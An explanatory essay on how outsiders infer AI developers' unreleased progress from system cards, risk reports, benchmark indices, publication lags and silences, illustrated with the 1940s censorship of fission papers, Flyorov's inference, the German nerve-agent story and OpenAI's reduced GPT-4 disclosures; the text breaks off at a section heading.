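# What AI developers' publications still reveal about their internal progress

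## What AI developers publish and how readers infer progress from it

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They publish research papers, documents that accompany their models and, more recently, periodic reports on the risks those models pose. Governments, investors, competitors and independent researchers read this material both for what it states and for clues about how far the work inside the company has progressed, which developers rarely say plainly. People read scientific literature this way long before AI, for instance when papers on nuclear fission stopped appearing in journals in the early 1940s.

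Readers can infer progress from publications only while what a company publishes keeps a fairly steady relation to what it knows. In AI that relation has weakened. Developers explain less about how they build their models than they used to (outside scores of their transparency have fallen), and they keep some of their strongest models for their own use. To judge internal progress, outsiders therefore need to know what each kind of document normally contains, who decides on its contents, and how much they can infer from what it leaves out.

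### The documents

A research paper describes one method or finding in enough detail for other specialists to check it. Researchers publish it under their own names, often online before or without peer review. For example, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from the research group Epoch AI and from Google DeepMind, provides its equation, data and code, and acknowledges that one of its central assumptions is strictly false. But such papers normally leave out whether the company uses the method in its own best models, which is what readers trying to infer internal progress want to know.

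Technical reports are more closely tied to products. In them, a developer's staff describe how they built a particular model and how well it performs. The reports usually aren't peer reviewed. Detailed ones give the model's size and design, its training data and the computing power used to build it, while sparse ones give little beyond test scores.

According to *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), system cards grew out of "model cards", which researchers proposed in 2018 as short standard descriptions of a single model. Meta later formalized the system card, arguing that risk arises in the whole product and not in the model alone. Today a developer issues a system card with a new model to report its capability and safety tests, and some developers still call it a model card. Outside testers contribute, but the developer edits the card. One day after Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026)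 for Claude Mythos Preview, it had to correct its account of findings by an outside group, Eleos AI Research, to match the latest version of the group's own report.

These cards follow no common template. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a review of 100 of them, found that technical categories appeared in more than 90%, while safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half. It also found large differences among leading developers. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 had the most extensive safety evaluations, while Meta's for Llama 4 focused on matters such as environmental footprint and fine-tuning. A missing category may therefore reflect only house style, so careful readers compare a card with the same company's earlier cards before drawing conclusions from an omission. The research institute Simula did this in *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, which compared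 the card with four older ones from Anthropic and others from OpenAI and Google.

Risk reports, in which a developer argues that the dangers of its models are acceptable, are the newest of these documents and the most useful for judging internal progress, because they can cover models that the public cannot use. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, sets the rules for its reports. Internal experts draft each report, colleagues and usually some trusted outsiders comment on it, and the chief executive and a designated "Responsible Scaling Officer" approve it. A new report appears every three to six months, whether or not a model has just come out. It must give test results and describe safeguards for each model it covers, and explain why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks. It covers every publicly deployed model,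 but it covers an internal model only if Anthropic determines that the model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of the models in an earlier report.

Anthropic may cut material from the public version of a risk report for legal reasons, to protect trade secrets, for public safety or for privacy, but it commits to disclosing that each cut exists. The contents list of its February 2026 report, for example, includes the entry "Appendix redacted". At least 200 employees receive the uncut text, which gives the company some reason to keep the two versions consistent. Outside review is also possible, on terms that vary. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* at the testing nonprofit METR. Anthropic had the right to veto its publication or redact any passage,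 and redacted nothing. The policy institute GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, judged risk reports valuable for transparency but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

Developers also publish research posts on their own websites, with no fixed format or schedule. A post typically presents one result with a few charts and leaves out the failed attempts and much of the method. Developers tend to reveal facts about internal work in passing in public statements like these. For example, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's voluntary disclosure that its researchers used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases.

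### The internal frontier and the public frontier

The internal frontier is the best set of models and methods a developer has on a given date, released or not. The public frontier is the best set that outsiders can use or read about on that date. Readers of company documents try to estimate the gap between the two.

A model used internally is not necessarily secret. Charnock and colleagues count a model as "internally deployed" if it does privileged work inside the company, such as AI research or generating training data, even when customers can use the same model. A developer whose staff rely on AI all day may therefore have nothing hidden. Secrecy matters because, as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out, internal deployment lies upstream of external deployment: if a company's best systems speed up its research, choices that no outsider can examine determine which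 products exist later and when. Outsiders also lack the usual information about such systems. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) observed that the public learns about a released system's capabilities at or soon after its release, but that nobody outside could tell whether internal systems went through the same assessment.

In August 2026 Anthropic gave unusually concrete evidence of how far its internal models were ahead of its released ones. Its risk report described an unreleased "Model 2", which staff used heavily for coding, agentic work and data generation, according to Axios in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic rated it "overall slightly more capable" than Mythos 5, then its most capable released model, in a passage quoted in the LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. The size of the lead depended on the measure.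 On a test of how far a model could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, a difference that Zvi Mowshowitz called a big jump in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

Three months later, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who described unreleased models at both companies as far more powerful than anything on sale. These sources are anonymous, and many of them want their employers to slow down, which gives them a motive to stress the danger. Their claim that a large gap exists is still credible, because both companies had by then shown mathematical results from models that nobody outside them could use.

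Researchers in the field had seen this coming, though they did not all agree. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier developers, four had done so before, and most of the others were academics. One question was whether companies would release models able to contribute meaningfully to frontier AI research, or keep them in-house. Of the 20 who clearly addressed it, half expected such models to stay internal and a fifth expected public release. The remaining six thought it would depend on the company, on government intervention or on the version, since a developer can sell a weaker model and keep the full one. (A higher figure in the paper's abstract, 17 of 25, belongs to a looser claim, that companies or governments would increasingly reserve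 systems with advanced coding or research abilities for themselves.)

The interviewees' reasons help a reader guess which companies will become secretive. Twelve mentioned competitive advantage, because selling a model that can do research gives rivals the same tool. Ten mentioned scarce computing power, which a company can use to serve customers or to run its own experiments. One of them thought that $100,000 of computing might replace $1 million of researchers' salaries. As a reason against secrecy, ten said that developers need revenue to keep raising funds. A startup founder thought people overrate the chance of secrecy because "holding a model back is expensive". Three doubted that developers could keep secrets at all, given staff turnover, espionage and parallel discovery.

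The study is small and its sample was not random. The team invited 182 people, and the 25 who accepted may be those with the most to say. A single author developed the themes, and an AI model, Claude, sorted the interviewees into the categories behind the headline count. The result is best read as a record of what informed people expected in late 2025. The interviewees gave mainly commercial reasons for secrecy, and those who raised security worried about copying or misuse by others. The study missed a problem described by Mills' sources, who say companies are struggling to make their newest models safe enough to release.

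### Reading the contents

The most direct way to infer a developer's progress is to take a statement it has published and work out what must be true inside the company for its staff to have written it. If the developer is honest, a reported capability shows at least what the company can do, but seldom the most it can do. In the August report, Anthropic wrote that it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered improvements. When a developer's own tests can no longer measure improvements in its most capable models, readers cannot measure them from the published results either.

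A developer's motives are even harder to infer from its publications. Anthropic stated in its report that it had no current plans to release Model 2. Mowshowitz suggested that the model might be too specialized for internal tasks, too dangerous, or too likely to help competitors. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it never means to release. The statement in the report is consistent with all of these explanations, so readers can't use it to tell which is correct.

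Developers also publish selectively, releasing some results and holding back others because of what they show. Charnock and colleagues explain why a developer might withhold information about its internal models. Rivals could infer a new training run well before release from figures on how the developer divides its computing power, and could shift towards internal research themselves if they learned that the developer had done so. Withholding this information makes a company look less advanced than it is. A model card usually has the opposite effect, making the model look better than it is, because the developer picks the tests on which the model does well.

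Both effects bear on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many test scores into one number per model. Epoch AI's *Overview* explains that the index draws on 41 benchmarks, or standardized tests, and links them through models that have taken more than one, so that models can be compared even if they took different tests. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, with an expected score of 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))). A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and a steeper slope makes the expected score rise faster above that point. For example, on two benchmarks of difficulty 145.4, a model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% if the slope is 0.08 and 72% if it is 0.21. Epoch AI estimates all these quantities together from the scores, without using release dates or computing power, and reports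 a 90% credible interval around each model's value. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to enter the index, because scores near 0% or 100% give little information about its capability.

Some of the scores come from developers' own cards and reports. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may have cherry-picked these, so it also uses its own test runs and independent leaderboards, which report results whether or not they are favorable. This deals reasonably well with selection among scores but does nothing about selection among models, because Epoch AI can test only models it has access to and has no data of its own on those that stay inside a company. The ECI tracks the public frontier. Anthropic keeps a separate internal version of the index, which it disclosed in the correction notes to its Mythos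 Preview card, and can place its unreleased models on that.

### Reading the dates

Readers can infer from a document's date that whatever it reports had happened by then, and probably some time before. The time between a developer getting a result and making it public is called the publication lag. For example, Field and colleagues note that OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before it released GPT-4.

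Lags of that size matter because models are improving quickly. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the best public models were improving by about 0.55 units a year on their original scale, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. At that pace, a reader who doesn't account for a six-month lag will underestimate a developer's progress by about half that gap.

Anthropic's policy requires a risk report to describe the company's models as of a "coverage date" no more than 30 days before publication. The August 2026 report, published on August 14, had a coverage date of July 15, the earliest the policy allowed. That was before the release of Claude Opus 5, so readers could not rely on the report for a complete account of that model. Mowshowitz remarked that a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed long.

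For most other documents, the lag varies and has no limit. System cards follow the release calendar, which depends on marketing and computing capacity as well as research, so several cards in one month may reflect a burst of progress or a busy launch season. Dates become informative when a reader knows a company's usual delay for that kind of document and sees the delay change.

### Reading silence

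The last kind of inference relies on the absence of publications. When a laboratory stops publishing on a topic, outsiders suspect a discovery. Whether they should depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the silence is if the laboratory has made a discovery than if it has not. A ratio of 1 means that the silence is not evidence either way. To update their belief, readers multiply their initial odds of a discovery by the ratio.

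As an invented example, suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that a developer has made a secret breakthrough in some area. The developer then publishes nothing on the subject for a year. An open developer, one that normally publishes, would probably hold back a breakthrough but would otherwise seldom be quiet, whereas a closed developer is quiet nearly all the time.

| | Open developer | Closed developer |
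|---|---|---|
| Probability of silence if there is a breakthrough | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| Probability of silence if there is none | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Likelihood ratio | 8 | about 1.06 |
| Chance of a breakthrough, given silence | about 47% | about 10.5% |

For the open developer, the odds rise from 1:9 to 8:9, which is a probability of 8/17, or about 47%. For the closed developer, they barely move, even though it is more likely than the open developer to stay silent about a real breakthrough. As the second row shows, silence has become normal for the closed developer, so an observer learns little from it. If the interviewees who expected research-capable models to stay in-house are right, silence will no longer be useful evidence about those models, which are what outsiders most want evidence about.

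The arithmetic is easy, but readers go wrong with the inputs. Suppose the open developer becomes secretive for purely commercial reasons and an outsider doesn't notice the change of policy. Using the old figures, the outsider would arrive at 47% when the right answer is nearer 10.5%. If the outsider then treated a second silent year as fresh evidence with the same ratio of 8, the estimate would rise to about 88%, although a single decision to stop publishing would explain both years.

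A promise to publish has the opposite effect and makes silence reassuring. Under its scaling policy, Anthropic must publish a risk analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose risks, from misalignment or automated research, significantly beyond those it has already analyzed in public. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the company would keep this promise nine times in ten and would never publish such an analysis without such a model. Silence then has probability 0.1 if the model exists and 1 if it does not, so a reader who initially put the chance of such a model at 10% should lower it to about 1%.

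How much the lack of a report should reassure readers depends on the wording of Anthropic's policy. The 30-day reporting period starts when Anthropic makes its own determination, and the test is added risk, so a model can be more capable than its predecessors without triggering the duty to report. The policy is also voluntary, and Anthropic revised it four times between February and July 2026. California's SB 53 legally requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Charnock and colleagues class these summaries among the private reports that go to regulators, so the public cannot use them to tell whether anything significant happened in a quarter without public disclosures.

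## The missing fission papers of 1940–1942 and a German misreading in 1943

In the best-known case of someone inferring a secret project from missing papers, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed in 1942 that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared from foreign journals, and correctly concluded that Western scientists were working on an atomic bomb. Histories of chemical warfare often repeat a story that German chemists noticed American publications on insecticides had stopped, and wrongly concluded that the Allies had discovered nerve agents. The evidence for the German inference is thin, and neither inference seems to have had much effect on events.

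### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

At the end of 1938, scientists in Germany and Scandinavia discovered that neutrons can split uranium nuclei, which they called fission. If each split released more than one new neutron, those neutrons could split further nuclei, and the resulting chain reaction would release enormous energy. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had been thinking about such a reaction since 1933, when no one knew of an element that could sustain it. *Scientists with a secret* (1976), which the historian Spencer Weart based on private papers and interviews, describes how Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists thought his reaction unworkable, which was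 true of the versions he then had in mind, and they found scientific secrecy alien.

Szilard was in New York when he heard about fission in January 1939. He took his worries to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who answered "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that they both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that one would happen and taking precautions.

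At about this time Szilard himself inferred something from secrecy. A secretary at Columbia mistakenly opened a telegram from Paris to a visiting physicist, George Placzek. Szilard remembered the message as "JOLIOT'S EXPERIMENTS SECRET". He concluded that Frédéric Joliot, who led a strong nuclear group in Paris, must be working on fission. He was right, but Joliot's group had started that work only after Placzek left Paris, so the telegram may well have been about something else.

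He wrote to Joliot on 2 February, warning that a chain reaction might lead to extremely dangerous bombs and that physicists might need to stop publishing on the subject. He promised to send a cable if his American colleagues agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, mentioning that he was working on fission but saying nothing about secrecy. The French had good reason to think Fermi would publish first if they waited. No cable came, and in mid-March Joliot and his collaborators Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski reported in *Nature* that fission does release neutrons.

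The Columbia physicists had found the same thing independently. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, then pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi considered publication basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to abide by the majority and asked the journal to wait. When he learned of the French paper, he thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the most important number, the average number of neutrons released per fission.

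On 31 March Szilard and the Austrian physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled Halban a plan. Physicists would keep sending papers to journals, to establish who had discovered what first, but the journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. The plan came close to working. Two prominent British physicists promised support, Niels Bohr went along with it despite his doubts, and a group in Washington agreed to withhold its future papers, which left only the French to accept.

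The French refused, for reasons that Weart reconstructs from their later recollections. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists. His team could hardly imagine everyone keeping to an unprecedented pact, especially one that seemed to come from two refugees on the fringe of the Columbia group. If others published first, the French might lose both the credit and the money they needed to develop nuclear power, which they thought was much closer than a bomb. They also doubted that manuscripts passing between four countries would stay out of Germany and the Soviet Union. Finally, an American news service had wrongly reported that the Washington group had already announced the French result in February. That group had seen only a harmless side effect of fission, but it seemed to the French that the secret was already out.

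On 22 April *Nature* published the French estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). The paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain George Thomson warned the government, and in Germany scientists wrote separately to the education ministry and the War Office. Soviet physicists may have written to their Academy of Sciences for the same reason. A publication therefore first brought the subject to governments' attention, more than a year before the American journals stopped publishing fission research.

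### How the American journals went quiet

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. Scientists in the United States and the Soviet Union, both still neutral, kept publishing almost as before. Szilard and Albert Einstein had prompted the US government to set up a uranium committee, but it did very little. At one of its meetings in April 1940, the most Szilard could get was a suggestion that the physicists might censor themselves.

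Szilard had already started with his own work, asking the *Physical Review* in February not to print a paper in which he calculated that a nuclear reactor would probably work. He then persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. Anderson and Fermi had also found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it a suitable moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep this quiet, but agreed after George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist, made the same request. The secret was valuable because German scientists later measured carbon's neutron absorption wrongly, gave up on carbon, and tried to use the rare isotope deuterium, of which they never had enough.

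In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would turn common uranium into a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. Szilard persuaded him to delay publication. On 15 June, however, the *Physical Review* printed a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley, who had observed the first step of the process without seeing its connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested the letter's publication.

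Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, then set up a system that closed the gap. He chaired a new subcommittee on uranium at the National Research Council, an advisory body of American scientists, and on his own initiative wrote to journal editors asking them to send him fission papers before printing them. His committee circulated each paper by post, released those it thought harmless and withheld the rest. Breit expected the withheld papers to be published eventually, with their original dates. Within a few weeks he had brought American fission research under full censorship without any government involvement.

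Weart lists the main discoveries that together made a bomb possible. Physicists published the early ones and withheld most of the later ones:

| Discovery | Who and when | Published at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrons can split uranium | Hahn, Strassmann, Frisch and Meitner, December 1938 | Yes |
| Each fission releases two or three neutrons | Groups in New York and Paris, March 1939 | Yes |
| The fissionable isotope is uranium-235 | Bohr and Wheeler, March 1939 | Yes |
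| Carbon is a suitable moderator | Anderson and Fermi, spring 1940 | No |
| A reactor can produce plutonium | Turner, spring 1940 | No, apart from the first step |
| Enough uranium-235 for a bomb can be isolated | Frisch and Peierls, spring 1940 | No |

Breit's system protected the contents of the papers. It did nothing to disguise the fact that they had stopped appearing.

### What Soviet physicists could still learn

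Foreign readers still had what physicists had published before the summer of 1940, and for some it was enough to make the case for a weapon. In February 1941 Viktor Maslov, a physicist in Kharkov, urged Marshal Timoshenko, the Soviet defence minister, to start work on military uses of atomic energy (*Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, 1941). He cited many recent studies, most of them foreign, which showed that a chain reaction was possible in uranium-235 or in natural uranium enriched with it. A cubic metre of uranium oxide, he wrote, could yield as much energy as the Dnieper dam produced in 25 years. He added that uranium could drive aircraft, ships and tanks over almost unlimited distances and, in all probability, serve as an explosive of unheard-of power.

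The information Maslov took from abroad corresponds to the first three rows of the table. His letter includes nothing from the later rows. He did not mention plutonium, and he gave no figure for the amount of uranium-235 that a bomb would need. His colleague V. S. Shpinel recalled in *Remarks on the paper by G A Goncharov and L D Ryabev* (2002) that they could not yet specify the size of their proposed bomb because nobody had established that amount. In Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls had worked on this problem a year earlier and kept the answer secret. The censorship of 1940 came too late to hide the idea of a bomb, but it withheld much of what a country would need to judge whether one was practical.

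Maslov wrote about eight months after Breit's censorship began, but he did not use the gap in the American journals as evidence, if he had noticed it. His main difficulty was isotope separation. Uranium-235 makes up only a small part of natural uranium, and most Soviet physicists were very sceptical that anyone could separate it in the quantities required. Maslov and his colleagues proposed to do it with a centrifuge, and he asked for a special laboratory to develop the method.

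The government made no decision on his request. Referees, including V. G. Khlopin, the chairman of the Academy of Sciences' uranium commission, had already given poor reviews to Maslov and Shpinel's invention application for a uranium bomb. Shpinel argued six decades later that the Soviet Union could have started two years sooner if officials had listened. He had a personal stake, and the historians Goncharov and Ryabev replied that the design would have failed because no material could form compact walls that stop all neutrons. The defence ministry's inventions department issued certificates for the proposals in December 1946, after the Americans had shown that a bomb was possible.

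### Flyorov's inference

Flyorov worked in Leningrad under Igor Kurchatov, who later led the Soviet bomb project. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* describes the experiment that made him known. In 1940 Kurchatov asked Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak to observe the neutrons coming from uranium. They used an ionization chamber, a device that detects charged particles, and it kept registering fissions after they removed the neutron source. Uranium nuclei were splitting without being hit, which physicists call spontaneous fission.

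Soviet nuclear research stalled after the German invasion of June 1941, and Flyorov trained as an engineer for bomber aircraft. He got permission to give a seminar in Kazan, where he argued for restarting the work. In 1942 he sent Kurchatov calculations on a fast-neutron chain reaction and a sketch of a bomb that would fire one piece of uranium into another. Kurchatov did not reply. Flyorov then wrote to Stalin, proposing a meeting of nuclear scientists and warning of enormous consequences if the West built a bomb first.

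Georgy Flyorov is usually said to have looked through foreign journals for American responses to the discovery of spontaneous fission and found none. On its own, this would have been weak evidence of secrecy, since scientists ignore many good papers, particularly in wartime. But according to a short anniversary profile, Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he then found that articles on nuclear subjects had vanished altogether from recent foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were working on nuclear weapons and that all of their work was secret.

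The profile gives only his observation and his conclusion, but the steps between them are easy to reconstruct. Fission had been a busy field. In February 1939 Fermi supposed that every nuclear laboratory was working on it, and Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986) found in *Nuclear Fission*, a study of how people reacted in 1939 to the discovery, that the prospect of an immensely destructive bomb was "common knowledge". A specialist also knew who should have been publishing. Fermi, Anderson, Szilard and Walter Zinn had all written about neutrons from fission in 1939, and McMillan and Abelson had an obvious next experiment to report. One silent author might have been ill or have changed subject, but so many authors in different laboratories were unlikely to fall silent independently. They had also stopped abruptly, in the middle of 1940, with the most interesting questions still open. Some papers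 must still have appeared, because Breit's committee let harmless ones through, but the work on chain reactions that Flyorov cared about was no longer being published.

The silence might still have had an innocent explanation. The journals had arrived with their other articles in place, so the post was not to blame. A sudden loss of interest was hard to believe in a field that promised a new source of energy. The most serious alternative was that American physicists had moved to other war work, such as radar. Flyorov had reason to take this seriously, because something similar had just happened to him. A foreign physicist who noticed a lack of Soviet nuclear papers in early 1942 and inferred a Soviet bomb project would have been wrong. The dates made a move to war work a less likely explanation in the American case. The papers had dried up about eighteen months before the United States entered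 the war, and those on fission had stopped within weeks of each other.

Flyorov was right about 1942, but the same conclusion about the Americans would have been wrong in the summer of 1940. The uranium committee in Washington was then nearly inactive, and physicists were censoring themselves as a precaution because they feared a bomb. The large American effort to build one came later. Flyorov could not have distinguished this precaution from a large bomb effort by the gap in publications alone.

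### How much the silence decided

The order of events suggests that Flyorov's inference mattered less to the Soviet bomb than such a good story might imply. Soon after the German invasion, and well before he wrote to Stalin, Soviet intelligence reported that Britain and the United States were launching major efforts to develop a fission weapon. Some of the early reports came from London. Until then, Soviet officials had assumed that nobody could build such a weapon in the foreseeable future. The reports gave them more direct reason to think that the British and Americans disagreed than missing articles could have.

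It is also unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Scientific Russia presents Flyorov's deduction as a triumph but says he was recalled to nuclear work in 1943 because intelligence had confirmed the Western project. The letter may still have helped by reminding officials that a capable physicist was ready to start, and Flyorov went on to play an important part in the Soviet programme.

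The failure of Maslov's appeal supports the same conclusion. In early 1941 the defence ministry had a physicist's argument for a uranium weapon, drawn from open literature, and did nothing. By 1943 the physics had not changed much, but the government had secret reports that foreign states were spending heavily on the idea. Missing papers are most useful to people with no better source, such as Flyorov at the air force academy. They can have added little to the reports that officials were already receiving from London.

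### The German story about nerve agents

Nerve agents are poisons that kill in tiny doses by disrupting the nervous system. Gerhard Schrader, a chemist at the German company I.G. Farben, discovered the first, tabun, in December 1936 while looking for new insecticides. Two years later he made a more toxic one, sarin. The Allies had nothing as deadly. *Nerve Gas* (1942), an item in the US War Department bulletin Tactical and Technical Trends, relayed unconfirmed reports that Germany had used such a gas in Russia and commented that American chemists knew of no practicable agent of this kind. Allied intelligence confirmed the existence of tabun only in 1945, after troops captured weapons filled with it.

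German officials nevertheless believed that their enemies had nerve agents too, and this belief is fairly well documented. In its 1971 history of chemical and biological weapons, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) says that the Germans generally overrated foreign chemical weapons, and cites several sources. SIPRI is more guarded about the missing publications. It repeats a story that "has often been quoted", in which the Germans noticed that Americans had stopped referring to insecticide work in public and took this as a sign that the Americans had found the nerve gases. The Americans were actually concealing the development of the insecticide DDT. SIPRI's only source for the story is *Chemical warfare: a study in restraints* (Brown, 1968), a book by a US Army officer.

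Later writers linked the story to a particular man and date. On 15 May 1943 Hitler met Otto Ambros, the I.G. Farben chemist who headed the industry's poison gas committee. Hitler remarked that Germany had a monopoly on tabun, and Ambros told him that other countries probably knew about it. Frank von Hippel (2022), an environmental health scientist who has written a history of chemicals, cites two modern histories in suggesting that Ambros may have misinterpreted a gap in American scientific journals, where military censors were blocking papers on DDT. Neither he nor SIPRI names a German who gave the missing articles as a reason for this belief, or cites a wartime German document that mentions them.

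Ambros gave other reasons. He testified to the Nuernberg Military Tribunal that he had told Hitler that tabun had appeared in print as early as 1902 and that sarin was in patents. He also said he had told the meeting that other countries could soon copy the gases and produce far more of them. He did not mention missing articles. His account needs some caution, because he was on trial and had good reason to present himself as a sober expert who had argued against gas warfare. But a suspicious gap in American journals would have helped his case, so he had no obvious motive to leave it out.

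In HistoryNet's *Merciful Lie?* (2011), the chemist Frank Dinan argued that Ambros probably misled Hitler on purpose, in which case there was no misreading. Dinan had searched the chemical literature from 1896 to 1912 without finding tabun, and pointed out that the company's patent was secret, as Ambros must have known. Dinan may be right, but his failed search is weaker evidence than it looks, because Ambros may have been thinking of a related compound when he spoke of 1902. Students of the German chemist August Michaelis had made an early compound of the same family by 1903, though nobody recognised its toxicity until Schrader's work.

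Popular retellings also make the story neater than the evidence supports. In *A History Of Chemical Warfare*, Goebel (2023) writes that American journals stopped all mention of toxic organophosphates, the chemical family that includes tabun, and that DDT, the compound the Americans were hiding, belonged to that family. DDT contains chlorine but no phosphorus, so it is not an organophosphate. If the Germans noticed anything, it was more likely the lack of public references to insecticide research that SIPRI describes.

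There is better evidence that the Americans kept quiet about DDT. In 1944 its manufacturer, the Geigy Company of New York, published an announcement titled *Now It Can Be Told*. The secrecy and the German mistake about Allied nerve agents were both real, but the evidence linking them is a few sentences in secondary works. The missing publications may have contributed to the mistake. There isn't enough evidence to say that they caused it or influenced what Ambros told Hitler.

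Even if the story is true, the Germans had other grounds for their belief. SIPRI notes that they suspected the Soviet Union because chemists in Kazan had long specialised in organophosphorus compounds. They also captured Allied gas masks containing an unfamiliar kind of treated charcoal and thought it was meant to protect against some new class of poison. The Allies had been worrying about hydrogen cyanide, which was already well known.

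Germany had reasons not to use its nerve agents even if it did not believe the Allies had any. The Allies had promised to retaliate with gas, they had large stocks of older gases, and later in the war they controlled the air over poorly protected German cities. Brown thought it mattered even more that armies had never accepted gas as an ordinary weapon.

### Why similar reasoning gave a true and a false conclusion

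Flyorov and the German chemists in the story were both right that the Americans were withholding something. When a busy field suddenly stops publishing, the silence supports that conclusion, but readers can't tell from it what the secret is. Flyorov and the chemists each inferred that from what they already knew.

That knowledge was a good guide for fission, because the Americans had published the first steps towards a chain reaction before they stopped, and a physicist could work out roughly where the next steps would lead. Even so, the missing papers might have been about reactors for power or for ships, which Joliot had thought a nearer prospect than weapons. Flyorov concluded that they were about a bomb partly because he had calculated that one could work.

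German chemists' own history was a much less reliable guide. I.G. Farben had found nerve agents while looking for insecticides, and the army learned of tabun because a 1935 decree required researchers to send samples of highly toxic substances to an army laboratory. Secrecy about an insecticide in Germany could therefore well mean a new weapon, but the United States was keeping DDT secret because it killed the lice and mosquitoes that spread disease among troops. American publications on insecticides were about as likely to stop if the United States had only DDT as if it had nerve agents, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1.

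Outsiders who watch AI companies can make the same error. When a developer stops publishing about a method, its rivals are likely to assume that it has found what they have just found. The remedy is to list what else the organisation might want to hide before settling on one explanation. The Germans could have done this. Invention & Technology's *The Short-lived Miracle Of DDT* explains that information about DDT was freely available to every country in the war because Switzerland was neutral, and the German army was itself spraying it against mosquito larvae in Greece and Yugoslavia.

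## OpenAI's GPT-4 report and the loss of technical detail

In 2020 OpenAI published enough about its language model GPT-3 for a well-funded rival to attempt a copy. In March 2023 it released GPT-4 with a 98-page report that left out nearly everything a rival would need to copy it. Other leading developers have since become more secretive too, although the best-known measure of that change overstates it for the industry as a whole.

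### What OpenAI stopped publishing

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) reported that GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. They gave the number of layers, the learning rate and other settings for it and for seven smaller versions. They also listed five sources of text and each one's share of the training mix. Web pages from the public archive Common Crawl made up 60% of the mix, and the model went through Wikipedia 3.4 times. They did not identify two of the sources, which were collections of books, but they did disclose a bug that had left some test material in the training data. They did not fix it because retraining would have cost too much.

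"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, also showed how to calculate the computing power (compute) used in training. For each token (a word or part of a word), each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Learning from the result takes about four more operations, which makes six per parameter per token. With 174.6 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the total is about 3.14 × 10²³ operations. A reader could check this figure, estimate what the training cost and work out how much larger a training run OpenAI could fund with a bigger budget. The paper's charts showed performance still improving steadily with compute, so a bigger successor was the obvious next step.

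OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) devotes one paragraph to how the company built the model. It describes GPT-4 as a Transformer, the standard design for language models, which OpenAI first trained to predict the next token and then adjusted using human ratings of its answers. OpenAI ends the paragraph by stating that the report gives no further details.

| | GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-4 (2023) |
|---|---|---|
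| Size | 175 billion parameters | Withheld |
| Architecture | 96 layers, with their width and attention pattern | "Transformer-style" |
| Hardware | V100 chips in a Microsoft cluster | Withheld |
| Training compute | 3.14 × 10²³ operations | Withheld |
| Data | Five sources with sizes and weights | Public and licensed data |
| Method | Learning rates, batch sizes and other settings | Next-token prediction, then human feedback |

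### OpenAI's reasons and its critics

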